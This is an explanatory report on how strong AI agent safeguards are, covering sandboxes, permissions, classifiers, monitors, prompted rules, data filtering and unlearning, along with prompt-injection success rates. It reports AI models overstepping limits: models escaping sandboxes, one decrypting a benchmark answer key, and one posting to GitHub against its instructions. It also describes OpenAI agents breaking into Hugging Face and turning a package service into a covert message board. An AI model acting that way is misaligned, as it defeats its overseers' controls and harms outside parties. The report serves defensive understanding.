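# How Strong Are the Safeguards on AI Agents? Capability Removal, Sandboxes, Permissions, Classifiers, Monitors and Prompted Rules

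## What AI agents are and where safeguards act on them

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop. The tools are ordinary software, such as a shell that runs commands, a web browser, a database or an email account. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and keep records, and the access that makes an agent useful also lets it do damage. That access is growing fast. *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 engineering account from Claude's developer, Anthropic, says that a year earlier the company's engineers would have rejected the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access is now routine.

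A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, limit or detect harmful action by an agent. A developer can remove a capability by withholding the knowledge, tool or credential that an action needs. The developer can also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks the agent's code can reach, or scope its permissions so that a check outside the model allows only some uses of a tool or credential. Two other safeguards are classifiers, models that score an input, output or proposed action and can block it before it takes effect, and monitors, systems that review the agent's actions or reasoning and raise an alarm or stop the run. Finally, the developer can write a rule into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. People usually rank these six tiers in that order, strongest first, on the argument that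 a clever message can persuade a model to ignore an instruction, but persuading the model doesn't give it a password it lacks.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, groups safeguards differently. It puts permissions and sandboxing under "access control", and classifiers under "detection and intervention". It also has a category for training a model to refuse harmful requests and keep to appropriate goals. Such training is not one of the six tiers, but the system prompt depends on it, because a model follows written rules only because it was trained to.

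### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a database or send an email by itself. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, does that work. The model and harness run in a loop, and one turn goes as follows.

1. The harness assembles the prompt: the system prompt, a list of the available tools, the user's request and a record of everything so far in the run.
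2. The model produces output. This is either a message for the user or a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the name of a tool and the values to run it with.
3. The harness reads the tool call and checks it against whatever rules the developer has set.
4. The harness runs the tool, and something happens outside the model: a search, a payment, a changed file.
5. The harness turns the result into text, adds it to the prompt and goes back to the first step.

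The loop ends when the model answers the user without calling a tool, or when the run hits a limit on time or cost.

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle its customer records, with one firm rule that the agent must never delete a record. When a clerk types that a customer has moved house, the model calls a search tool, and the harness runs the search and returns the record. The model then calls an update tool with the new address, and the harness makes the change. If the model called for a deletion instead, that call would be only text until the harness ran it, so there would be time to stop it. Tool results can also bring in harmful instructions, because whatever a tool returns, including an email from a stranger, goes into the same prompt as the shop's own instructions.

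| Safeguard | Where it acts | How it would enforce the shop's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Capability removal | Before the run, in the choice of tools and credentials | The agent gets tools to search and edit records, but no delete tool and no database password. |
| Sandbox | Around the tool as it runs (step 4) | The agent's code works on a copy of the records and has no network route to the live database. |
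| Permission scoping | At the harness or the database (steps 3 and 4) | The agent logs in to the live database under an account whose delete commands the database rejects. |
| Classifier | On text going into the model (steps 1 and 5) or on its output (steps 2 and 3) | A second model scores each proposed tool call and blocks any that looks like a deletion. |
| Monitor | Beside the loop or after it, on the log of actions and reasoning | A system reviews the log and alerts staff, or stops the run, when records start to disappear. |
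| System prompt | In the prompt (step 1) | The standing instructions tell the model never to delete a customer record. |

Real products apply several of these safeguards at the same point. Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and Claude Cowork (its desktop agent for office work) send tool calls through proxies that enforce network and file policy. The same proxies can inspect what a tool returns before the model sees it, and Anthropic says a small, fast model is enough for this.

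Classifiers and monitors can use the same kind of model and differ mostly in when they act. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists asynchronous monitoring separately from "blocking interventions", which include sandboxes and blocking classifiers. A classifier can save the shop's record by blocking the fourth step, whereas a monitor run on the log an hour later can help staff limit the loss.

### Deterministic and probabilistic safeguards

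A deterministic safeguard is enforced by code or hardware and gives the same result whatever the model outputs. For example, if a database rejects delete commands from an agent's account, the agent can't use that account to delete a customer record, however many times it tries. A probabilistic safeguard, such as a rule in the system prompt, depends on a model's judgement or disposition, so it fails some of the time. Anthropic draws the same distinction between the environment in which an agent runs, where engineers can set hard boundaries, and the model, where defences "shape only what the agent tends to do".

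Sandboxes and permission scoping are deterministic, while classifiers and system prompts are probabilistic. Capability removal and monitors can be either. Removing a tool or a password is deterministic, but removing knowledge is much less so. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may reconstruct what developers filtered out of its training data, and that a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Monitors are usually models, which are probabilistic, but a shop could also write a deterministic rule that sounds an alarm whenever the number of customer records falls.

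Deterministic safeguards can still fail, because software has bugs and people write the wrong rules. Such a flaw lets through every attempt that uses it until someone fixes it, whereas a probabilistic safeguard lets through some fraction of attempts more or less indefinitely.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks by where they start: with the user, with the model or with an outside attacker.

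User misuse can be malicious or careless. A clerk with a grudge might tell the agent to delete the customer list. Another, in a hurry, might tell it to "clear out the old accounts" without thinking about which accounts that includes.

Model misbehaviour is harm that nobody asked for. The shop's agent, told to tidy up duplicates, might delete one record of each pair. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and identify the benchmark they were running on to decrypt its answer key. The company thinks greater capability does not solve the problem, because stronger models misread situations less and make fewer obvious errors than weaker ones but are better at finding ways around restrictions, including ways that nobody thought to forbid.

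Outside attackers get in through tools, files or the network. Some use conventional attacks on the software around the model. Others use prompt injection, placing hostile instructions in content the agent reads or in text they trick a user into pasting. For example, a customer's email to the shop could contain hidden instructions to delete that customer's purchase history.

A deterministic safeguard does not depend on which of these is happening. If a credential never enters the sandbox, the agent cannot leak it, whoever is behind the attempt. Safeguards that rely on a model's judgement can work well against one source and poorly against another. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test reported, but in tests without production safeguards it refused malicious requests at the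 lowest rate of the models compared.

### How to measure strength

A safeguard's strength depends partly on its coverage, the share of routes to a harm on which it acts. For example, the shop's database may reject every delete command but still accept an edit that overwrites each field of a record with blanks, so the customer's data is lost even though the block on delete commands never failed.

Blast radius is the most damage an agent could do if every probabilistic safeguard failed. The shop could lose its whole customer table if the agent's login can delete records, but perhaps only one day's changes if there is a nightly backup the agent can't reach. Anthropic divides the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the possible damage keeps growing as agents gain capability and access.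 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged the blast radius too high. It also says that an agent with read-only access to a database can be deployed far more widely than one that can write to the live system.

The other two measures are rates: how often a safeguard fails on one attempt, and how often it fails at least once over many. Call the failure rate on one attempt *p*. The safeguard then holds on one attempt with probability 1 − *p*, and on *n* attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one failure is what remains:

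1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The formula assumes that *p* stays the same and that the outcome of one attempt doesn't affect the next. Under those assumptions, a safeguard that fails once in a thousand attempts has about an even chance of failing at least once in 693, and an attacker who can email the shop can easily make that many. A single-attempt score doesn't show how the risk grows with repeated attempts, and some developers publish only that. In a comparison of safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported prompt-injection success over repeated attempts for Claude Opus 4.8, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5.

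### What the prompt-injection figures show

Much of the published evidence comes from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs contests to break AI systems. Its Agent Red Teaming benchmark, built with the UK AI Security Institute, tests whether hostile text in a tool's output can get an agent to leak secrets, pursue another goal, produce prohibited content or take a prohibited action. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 "adaptive" attempts. The formula gives 9.5% when *p* is 0.001 and *n* is 100.

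Rounding alone could explain why the measured figure is lower. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the successor model, gives the exact results for Opus 4.7 after 100 attempts as 6.0% when the model reasons at length before acting and 4.8% when it does not. A true single-attempt rate of 0.06% would be rounded to 0.1%, and over 100 independent attempts it would produce 5.8%.

The other possible explanation is that some scenarios were harder to break than others. Suppose no attempt could succeed in 18 of the test's 19 scenarios, and 1.9% of attempts succeeded in the last. The average success rate per attempt would still be 0.1%, but the average after 100 attempts would be only about 4.5%, because repeated attempts would never succeed in the other 18. Any such variation between scenarios makes the result lower than the formula's.

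The test did not measure whether the model grows more resistant with repeated attempts, so the gap is not evidence that it does. The gap is also little evidence about an attacker who learns from failure, despite the word "adaptive". Anthropic explains in the same system card that Gray Swan drew the attacks from an existing pool and chose ones that had worked on several models. People had refined those attacks against earlier systems. Anthropic now calls the benchmark largely saturated, and OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have also saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

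Harder tests give very different numbers. The table compares Opus 4.7 with an older model and a newer one, Claude Fable 5.1. The older model's results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and Anthropic published Fable 5.1's results in September 2026. The coding and browser rows show results without the detectors for injected text that Anthropic adds in its products.

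| Model and test | Success per attempt | Success over many attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.7, Agent Red Teaming | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Opus 4.7, coding, automated attacker | 2.34% | 60% after 200 | 99% |
| Opus 4.7, browser, professional attackers | 40% | 78% after 10 | 99% |
| Fable 5.1, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.07% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.0% |
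| Fable 5.1, coding, automated attacker | 9.26% | 78% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 95% after 200 | over 99.9% |

For Opus 4.7 alone, the single-attempt rate ranges from 0.1% to 40%. The browser rate is high partly because the professionals developed their attacks against that model, but a determined attacker would do the same. The coding and browser rows differ from the formula by more than rounding can explain. Attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and fail every time in others. In 9 of the 40 coding scenarios, all 200 attempts against Fable 5.1 failed, which would be almost impossible if every attempt had the same 9.26% chance of success.

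Fable 5.1 has the best result of the models Anthropic compares on the newer Gray Swan benchmark. Attacks on the strongest model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time, and attacks on most of the others succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time. The match between Fable 5.1's rate and the formula means little, because the rate is based on five successes in 7,124 runs and 15 attempts are too few to show unevenness between scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November.

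The two coding rows for Fable 5.1 describe a whole product, which also includes the older Opus 4.8. When a classifier flags a request as a possible cyberattack, Anthropic's system hands it to Opus 4.8. In the first coding test, 95% of the requests that got a valid response went that way, and none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. In this product, a safeguard against misuse by users therefore made prompt injection easier.

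Adding the detectors cut the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the detectors. Anthropic describes the set-up as highly permissive, because real attackers can rarely practise on their target and each extra attempt makes detection more likely.

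## Removing the capability

People use "removal" for two measures. The first is removing access by leaving a tool, credential or connection out of the system around the model, which can make an action impossible. The second is removing knowledge from the model, which usually makes the action harder. How much harder depends on what the agent can look up and who can retrain the model.

### Removing access

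If the shop's agent has no delete tool and no database password, it can't delete anything from the database, even when a hostile email convinces the model to try. Permission scoping, such as a read-only login, still lets the agent reach the database but checks what it can do there. Someone must write that check correctly and keep it correct as the database changes, whereas removing the capability requires no such check.

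The hard part is making sure the agent has no other way to do the same thing. A shell can do almost anything the computer it runs on can do, so removing the delete tool achieves little if the agent also has a shell on a machine that stores the database password in a file.

Removing access also works only for whoever controls the harness. A shop that runs its own agent can decide which tools it gets, but the developer of an open-weight model can't, because anyone can download the model and connect whatever tools they like. Users can also disable refusals and monitoring, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out. But a gap in the model's knowledge remains in a downloaded copy until someone trains the knowledge back in, so much of the research on removing knowledge concerns open-weight models.

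### How developers remove knowledge

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge collection of documents. Data filtering changes that collection before the model sees it:

1. The developer chooses an unwanted subject and gathers examples of text about it.
2. From those examples the developer builds a filter, which can be a list of keywords, a classifier or both.
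3. The filter flags documents in the collection, and the developer drops them.
4. The developer trains a model from scratch on the rest.

Unlearning starts from a finished model. Researchers often use a method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) as the standard of comparison, and Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, place it at or near the best of its kind. It has three steps:

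1. The developer collects one set of text on the unwanted subject and another on subjects the model should keep.
2. Further training on the unwanted text pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern.
3. The same training keeps the model's internal activity on the other text close to what it was before.

Unlearning is much cheaper than training a new model, but the early methods were easy to reverse. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, that regained most of its hazardous capability after fine-tuning (further training) on ten unrelated examples. Another recovery technique returned a model's score on hazardous biology questions to 64.7%, against 64.4% before unlearning, without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so the knowledge was still in the model. *Faithful Dual-constrained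 Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) also attributes the weakness to models learning to suppress the target knowledge without erasing it, and proposes a method that outperformed earlier ones in its experiments. The Frontier Model Forum still classes unlearning as exploratory and says developers rely more on safeguards they apply after deployment.

### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

Filtering the training data has held up better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on all the data and others on a filtered version. The filtering was meant to keep out biology knowledge that is fairly harmless itself but serves as a stand-in for knowledge useful in making weapons.

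The researchers had another language model draw up a list of keywords from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these keywords to need further review. A small classifier could then review the rest and keep the harmless ones, using less than 1% as much computing as training. The team used the classifier only for a weaker version of the filter, and only on the last 50 billion tokens. In the main phase of training, both versions dropped every document that the keyword list flagged.

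The filtered models did no better than chance on questions where they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions, but the knowledge was suppressed further by circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. Standard tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading showed no overall loss from filtering, although O'Brien and colleagues warn that discarding so much data could have effects that these tests miss.

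The team then tried to train the knowledge back in. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the safeguards added after training could withstand. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. Companies routinely fine-tune models for their own work, so they could break a safeguard without meaning to.

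In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much, and the researchers say that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing, assuming about ten hours on one high-end chip at $5 an hour and an attacker who already has suitable text.

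O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle to restoring filtered knowledge may be getting the text to fine-tune on. Their fine-tuning data came from a research project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and dangerous material could be harder to assemble. If so, filtering protects best when the missing knowledge is scarce, and would protect much less against someone who can download a good textbook on the subject.

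### What a search tool gives back

An agent may be able to recover what a filter removed without retraining. *Deep Ignorance* included an "open-book" test of 1,000 questions, each accompanied by the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such passages, so it complements filtering, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with open-book access.

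An agent with a search tool can look up knowledge that the developer kept out of training. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if information is that easy to find, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. This argument works for a single fact but is less convincing for an agent that can read fifty documents, combine them and act on the result.

However, the researchers designed the open-book test so that a non-expert could answer its questions at once with the summary in hand. In real work, an agent must also know what to search for and which results to trust, and human experts search better in their own field than novices do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, from August 2026, reported no known direct test of whether this holds for large models. Filtering may slow down an agent that can search, but nobody has shown by how much.

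Search can also weaken a model's refusals. *SafeSearch* (2025) found that search agents were more likely to produce harmful output, and that this was associated with unsafe searches. In *COMPASS* (2026), adding retrieved text alone raised the rate of harmful answers, and having the agent think before searching did not solve the problem. Adding search to a filtered model could therefore restore some of the missing knowledge and make the model more likely to use it.

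O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting its own model could get around this by training the model without the sensitive knowledge, putting that knowledge in a separate database and connecting the database only for trusted users. The company would still need to limit the agent's general search tool for everyone else, or the agent could find the same material on the web.

Removing knowledge from a model does not protect against many of the things that can go wrong with agents. The shop's agent needs no rare expertise to delete a customer, and a developer could hardly filter out how to delete a database record from the training data and still have a useful coding agent. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small share of the training documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text or trying to comply with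 harmful requests.

### Stronger methods in 2026

Filtering whole documents is imprecise. If an article on farming contains one sentence about a disease, the filter must either keep that sentence or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, labelled a sample of tokens as medical or not, and trained a small classifier to label the whole collection. The stronger version of their method replaced each medical token with a blank placeholder and did not train the model on its predictions at those positions.

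The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much computing power. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Undoing the token filter also took 13 times as much fine-tuning as undoing RMU.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds active suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered collection, the method takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. The table gives results for the paper's largest model, which has about 1 billion parameters. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the correct answer, so a good method raises it a lot for medicine and only a little for biology, a related subject that the model should still know.

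| Method | Added loss, medical questions | Added loss, biology questions | Fine-tuning tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

RMU initially reduced medical knowledge the most, so a test run only at release would rank it first, but it was nearly as easy to undo as filtering alone. Undoing suppression took 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning, which is 20 times as much as undoing filtering alone but only about one ten-thousandth of the pretraining data. Under a longer attack, suppression lost its advantage over token filtering on medical questions.

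These totals are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the experiments used different models, subjects and criteria for when a safeguard was undone. Glarou and Jaggi's criterion was that the model predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. A model that meets it might not answer medical questions equally well.

It is unclear whether removed capabilities are harder to restore in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that work on protein sequences instead of language. Filtering hurt the larger models more, and restoring them cost more, but restoring the largest, with 3 billion parameters, cost only $47 to $79. The share of pretraining needed to restore a model's ability to predict viral sequences grew with model size. Rathi and Radford found the reverse in language models.

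### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported a test of filtering on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot saw the new model's hacking ability rise steadily during training. The company traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot removed both before releasing the weights, but kept the general coding tasks.

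Moonshot then tested the effect of the cuts using recently disclosed flaws in real software. For each flaw, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to write a working exploit. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had scored 33.3% and that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7%.

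Removing the data reduced the capability but did not eliminate it. Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57 points from Kimi K3's level, and the cuts reduced that gain by about a sixth. The share of tasks the model failed did double, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker could make up some of the difference by trying again. If attempts were independent, a model that solves 81% of tasks in three attempts would solve at most about 94% in five.

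One reason for the small effect may be that Moonshot started too late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so filtering the new training data could not erase what Kimi K3 had already learned. General skill probably matters more, because finding a flaw that an attacker can exploit takes much the same ability as finding any other bug, and Moonshot wanted a model good at finding bugs. The filter may also have missed some security material. The scores alone don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

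AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as not wanting to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a more modest aim than removing the capability. The cuts fit that aim, since they lowered the model's score on Moonshot's own test from above DeepSeek's to below it. But a model that can exploit four in five of these flaws still has the capability, and a developer cannot recall open weights after people have downloaded them.

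Like Moonshot, the Beam model's developer filters this kind of material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping collections of exploits, malware source code and practical attack methods out of training, and training the model to refuse cyberattack requests. The report still rates the model's autonomous ability as "competent but clearly bounded" on 50 hacking challenges from the security firm Irregular.

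### What removal costs

Removing an agent's access to a tool causes little inconvenience and is easy to reverse. If a customer asks a shop to erase their data and the shop's agent has no delete tool, a member of staff has to do it. The shop can easily give the tool to another agent later. Removing knowledge from a model, by contrast, affects everyone who uses it, and the developer has to train the model again to put the knowledge back.

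Much of the knowledge that could help an attacker is useful to honest people too. For example, the Frontier Model Forum notes that pathogen data helps researchers develop vaccines, and warns that removing all such material would badly damage legitimate scientific, medical and security work. But a narrow filter leaves general knowledge that a model can use to rebuild what was removed. Moonshot chose to keep general coding, so honest programmers lost little and the hacking score stayed high.

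Security researchers have a particular reason to object to removing hacking ability from AI models. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that good defence needs investment in offensive AI, because defenders have to find weaknesses before attackers do. Moonshot similarly argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Removing the ability from one developer's models also has limited effect while attackers can use another's. By Moonshot's figures, an attacker who finds Kimi K3.1 Pro too weak at hacking could switch to DeepSeek's model.

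Filtering can also make a model harder to control. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with whole documents filtered out refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. But the model with medical tokens replaced by placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions.

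Some researchers are trying to make unwanted knowledge removable, so that a developer can give different users versions of a model with or without it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confines this knowledge to chosen parameters during training, so that the developer can remove them afterwards. When both methods removed the same amount of unwanted knowledge, this one preserved more of the wanted knowledge than data filtering did, but it used more computing power.

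*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few for each token. Only a designated group of experts learns from hazardous text, while the others learn to handle general text without that group's help. The developer can then delete the designated experts. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this general approach can produce two models, one that keeps the capability, for trusted users, and one that lacks it, for everyone else. The developer would still have to guard the complete model and decide whom to trust with it.

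## Sandboxing

A coding agent needs a shell to do its job, so its developer can't remove the shell. The developer can instead run the agent in a sandbox, which limits what its commands can reach.

That limit holds only if the sandbox has no other way out. Every sandbox shares something with the computer it runs on, and most also exchange data with other systems. The types of isolation differ in how much they share.

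### Types of isolation

A program can open a file or send data over a network only by sending a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles these calls.

A process sandbox adds rules that the computer's ordinary kernel enforces on a program. If the program tries to open a forbidden file, the kernel blocks it. This barely slows the program down, but the program still runs on the same system as the user's files, so someone has to list correctly which ones it may access.

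A container gives a group of programs its own file system, list of processes and network settings. Programs inside can't open the host computer's other files because those files aren't in the container's file system. But all the containers on a machine normally share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let a program break out. A container system called gVisor reduces this risk by running a second kernel, as an ordinary program, between the container and the host's kernel. The second kernel handles most system calls itself, so the host's kernel receives far fewer.

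A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. Software called a hypervisor divides the physical hardware between virtual machines, so an agent that takes over the kernel inside one of them still needs a flaw in the hypervisor to get out. A hypervisor does much less than a kernel, so an attacker has fewer functions to attack. Virtual machines start more slowly and use more memory, though cloud companies now use stripped-down versions that start in a fraction of a second.

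Even virtual machines on the same computer share physical hardware, including the processor and its cache, a small store of recently used data. Programs in separate virtual machines can sometimes use this shared hardware to pass messages to each other.

### Covert channels

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how someone could run another person's program on private data and be sure that it would not pass the data to the program's owner. He described three kinds of channel that could leak the data. One is storage, such as a file that the program writes and its owner later reads. Another is legitimate output, such as a bill for using the program, because the amount charged could encode a secret. The third is a covert channel, which nobody intended to carry information. For example, a program can vary how heavily it loads the computer,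 and another program can detect the pattern by measuring its own speed.

Lampson's simplest solution was total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. Since most programs need to call others, he added a rule that if a confined program calls a program that isn't trustworthy, the second program must be confined too. Under this rule, a developer who runs an agent in a virtual machine and lets it use a shared service must either trust the service completely or confine it as well.

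A covert channel needs a receiver, and an agent working alone has nobody to signal to, so these channels long mattered mostly to people guarding military secrets or protecting cloud customers from one another. AI companies now run thousands of agents side by side on the same hardware, and any of them could receive another's signals.

### Why network access is the hardest part

A developer can usually list the files an agent needs, copy them into the sandbox and leave everything else out. Network connections are harder to limit because they lead to computers the developer doesn't control, which have connections of their own. Network connections also carry data both ways, so one that lets an agent read documentation can bring in hostile instructions or carry out a password.

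Cutting off the agent's network access is simple and effective, but then the agent can't install software, look anything up or use an online service. Most developers therefore use egress control, which limits the destinations the agent's traffic may reach. The agent can use any function it finds at an allowed destination, so the limit is weaker when those destinations offer more functions. For example, an outside report showed that Claude Cowork could leak a user's files through an address that Anthropic had approved.

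Developers often give a sandbox an internet connection so that the agent can download software packages, which are code that other people have published for reuse. Many companies instead run an internal service that downloads the packages and gives copies to the sandbox. The sandbox then needs no internet connection of its own, but the service still has one.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different type of isolation in each of its three main agent products, depending on where the code runs and who supervises it.

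| Product | Isolation | Where the code runs | What a misbehaving agent could still damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | gVisor container | Anthropic's servers | Temporary files from one session |
| Claude Code | Process sandbox | The user's computer | The project folder |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine | The user's computer | The folders the user shares with it |

When Claude runs code in claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, nothing runs on the user's computer and the files last for only one session. The agent can do little harm there, but it also can't work directly on the user's files. Anthropic mainly wanted to protect its own systems and isolate customers from one another. It focused its security review on the software it had written around gVisor, reasoning that gVisor had already withstood well-funded attackers.

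Claude Code needs access to the user's files, shell and network to be useful. At first it could read files freely but had to ask the user before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Within weeks users were approving so many requests that they paid less attention to each. Anthropic then added a sandbox built on tools for macOS and Linux. Inside the sandbox, Claude Code can read files and write to the project folder without asking, but it has no network access by default.

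The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. That figure measures convenience, not how many attacks the sandbox stops, though users may read each prompt more carefully when there are fewer. The sandbox lets the agent read files outside the project folder, so protecting the user's secrets depends heavily on the network block. Anthropic has published the sandbox's code, so outsiders can check it.

A sandbox protects only against what runs inside it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the project. The company fixed them by making Claude Code wait for that agreement before processing the project's settings.

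Cowork's users often can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their approval. Cowork's virtual machine can access the folder the user selects and a Claude settings folder, but none of the computer's other files. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine. Cowork can also open a folder as read-only, or allow changes but no deletions, which would suit the shop's customer records.

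In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, which Anthropic saw as a security advantage. Claude Code has a privileged process outside its sandbox that decides whether each command must run inside, and a hostile prompt or a tired user could lead that process to run a command without protection. Cowork had no such process to grant exceptions.

Anthropic later moved the loop out of the virtual machine, because Cowork stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Claude can now respond when that happens and help the user fix the problem, and the code it writes still runs inside the machine. Anthropic says the change had minimal effect on security, since the virtual machine still controls which files and networks that code can reach. That is true of the code, but the design now also depends on the outside software never running the model's commands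 outside the virtual machine.

Anthropic also moved local connectors, programs that link Claude to other software on the computer, out of the virtual machine. The connectors had been hard to audit, updates to the virtual machine broke them, and some needed to work with programs on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

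Stronger isolation also made Cowork harder to supervise. Many companies install security software on every computer to detect suspicious behaviour, but this software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can collect the virtual machine's logs afterwards, which Anthropic acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. A company that wants to detect an agent's misbehaviour as it happens may therefore prefer a weaker sandbox that its security software can monitor.

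### A more persistent model

Sometimes a sandbox works only because no model has searched hard enough for a flaw. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test of a model trained to work by itself for long periods. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

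The sandbox was supposed to block access to GitHub. After an hour, the model found a flaw, bypassed the block and opened a pull request, a public proposal to change a project's code. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

The leak did the contest no harm because the model had found a better way to train the small model. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request but couldn't undo the leak, because other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cite it. If the model had published a password or a customer's data, closing the request would also have been too late.

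OpenAI attributes the difference between the models to persistence. A model that tries more things is more likely to find a case that the sandbox's designers missed. The fact that a sandbox contained older models is therefore weak evidence that it will contain a newer one.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Much of what is known comes from two OpenAI documents, a technical report and a shorter account titled *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

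The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without the classifiers that protect its public products. An internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

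Each agent worked in its own container without direct internet access. To let agents install packages, OpenAI connected the containers to its own copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. This copy could download packages from the internet. Some training runs also had limited web access through a separate service.

The trouble began in training, two months before the break-in. Times in the table are in UTC.

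| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Others soon began leaving notes too, and Artifactory became a message board. |
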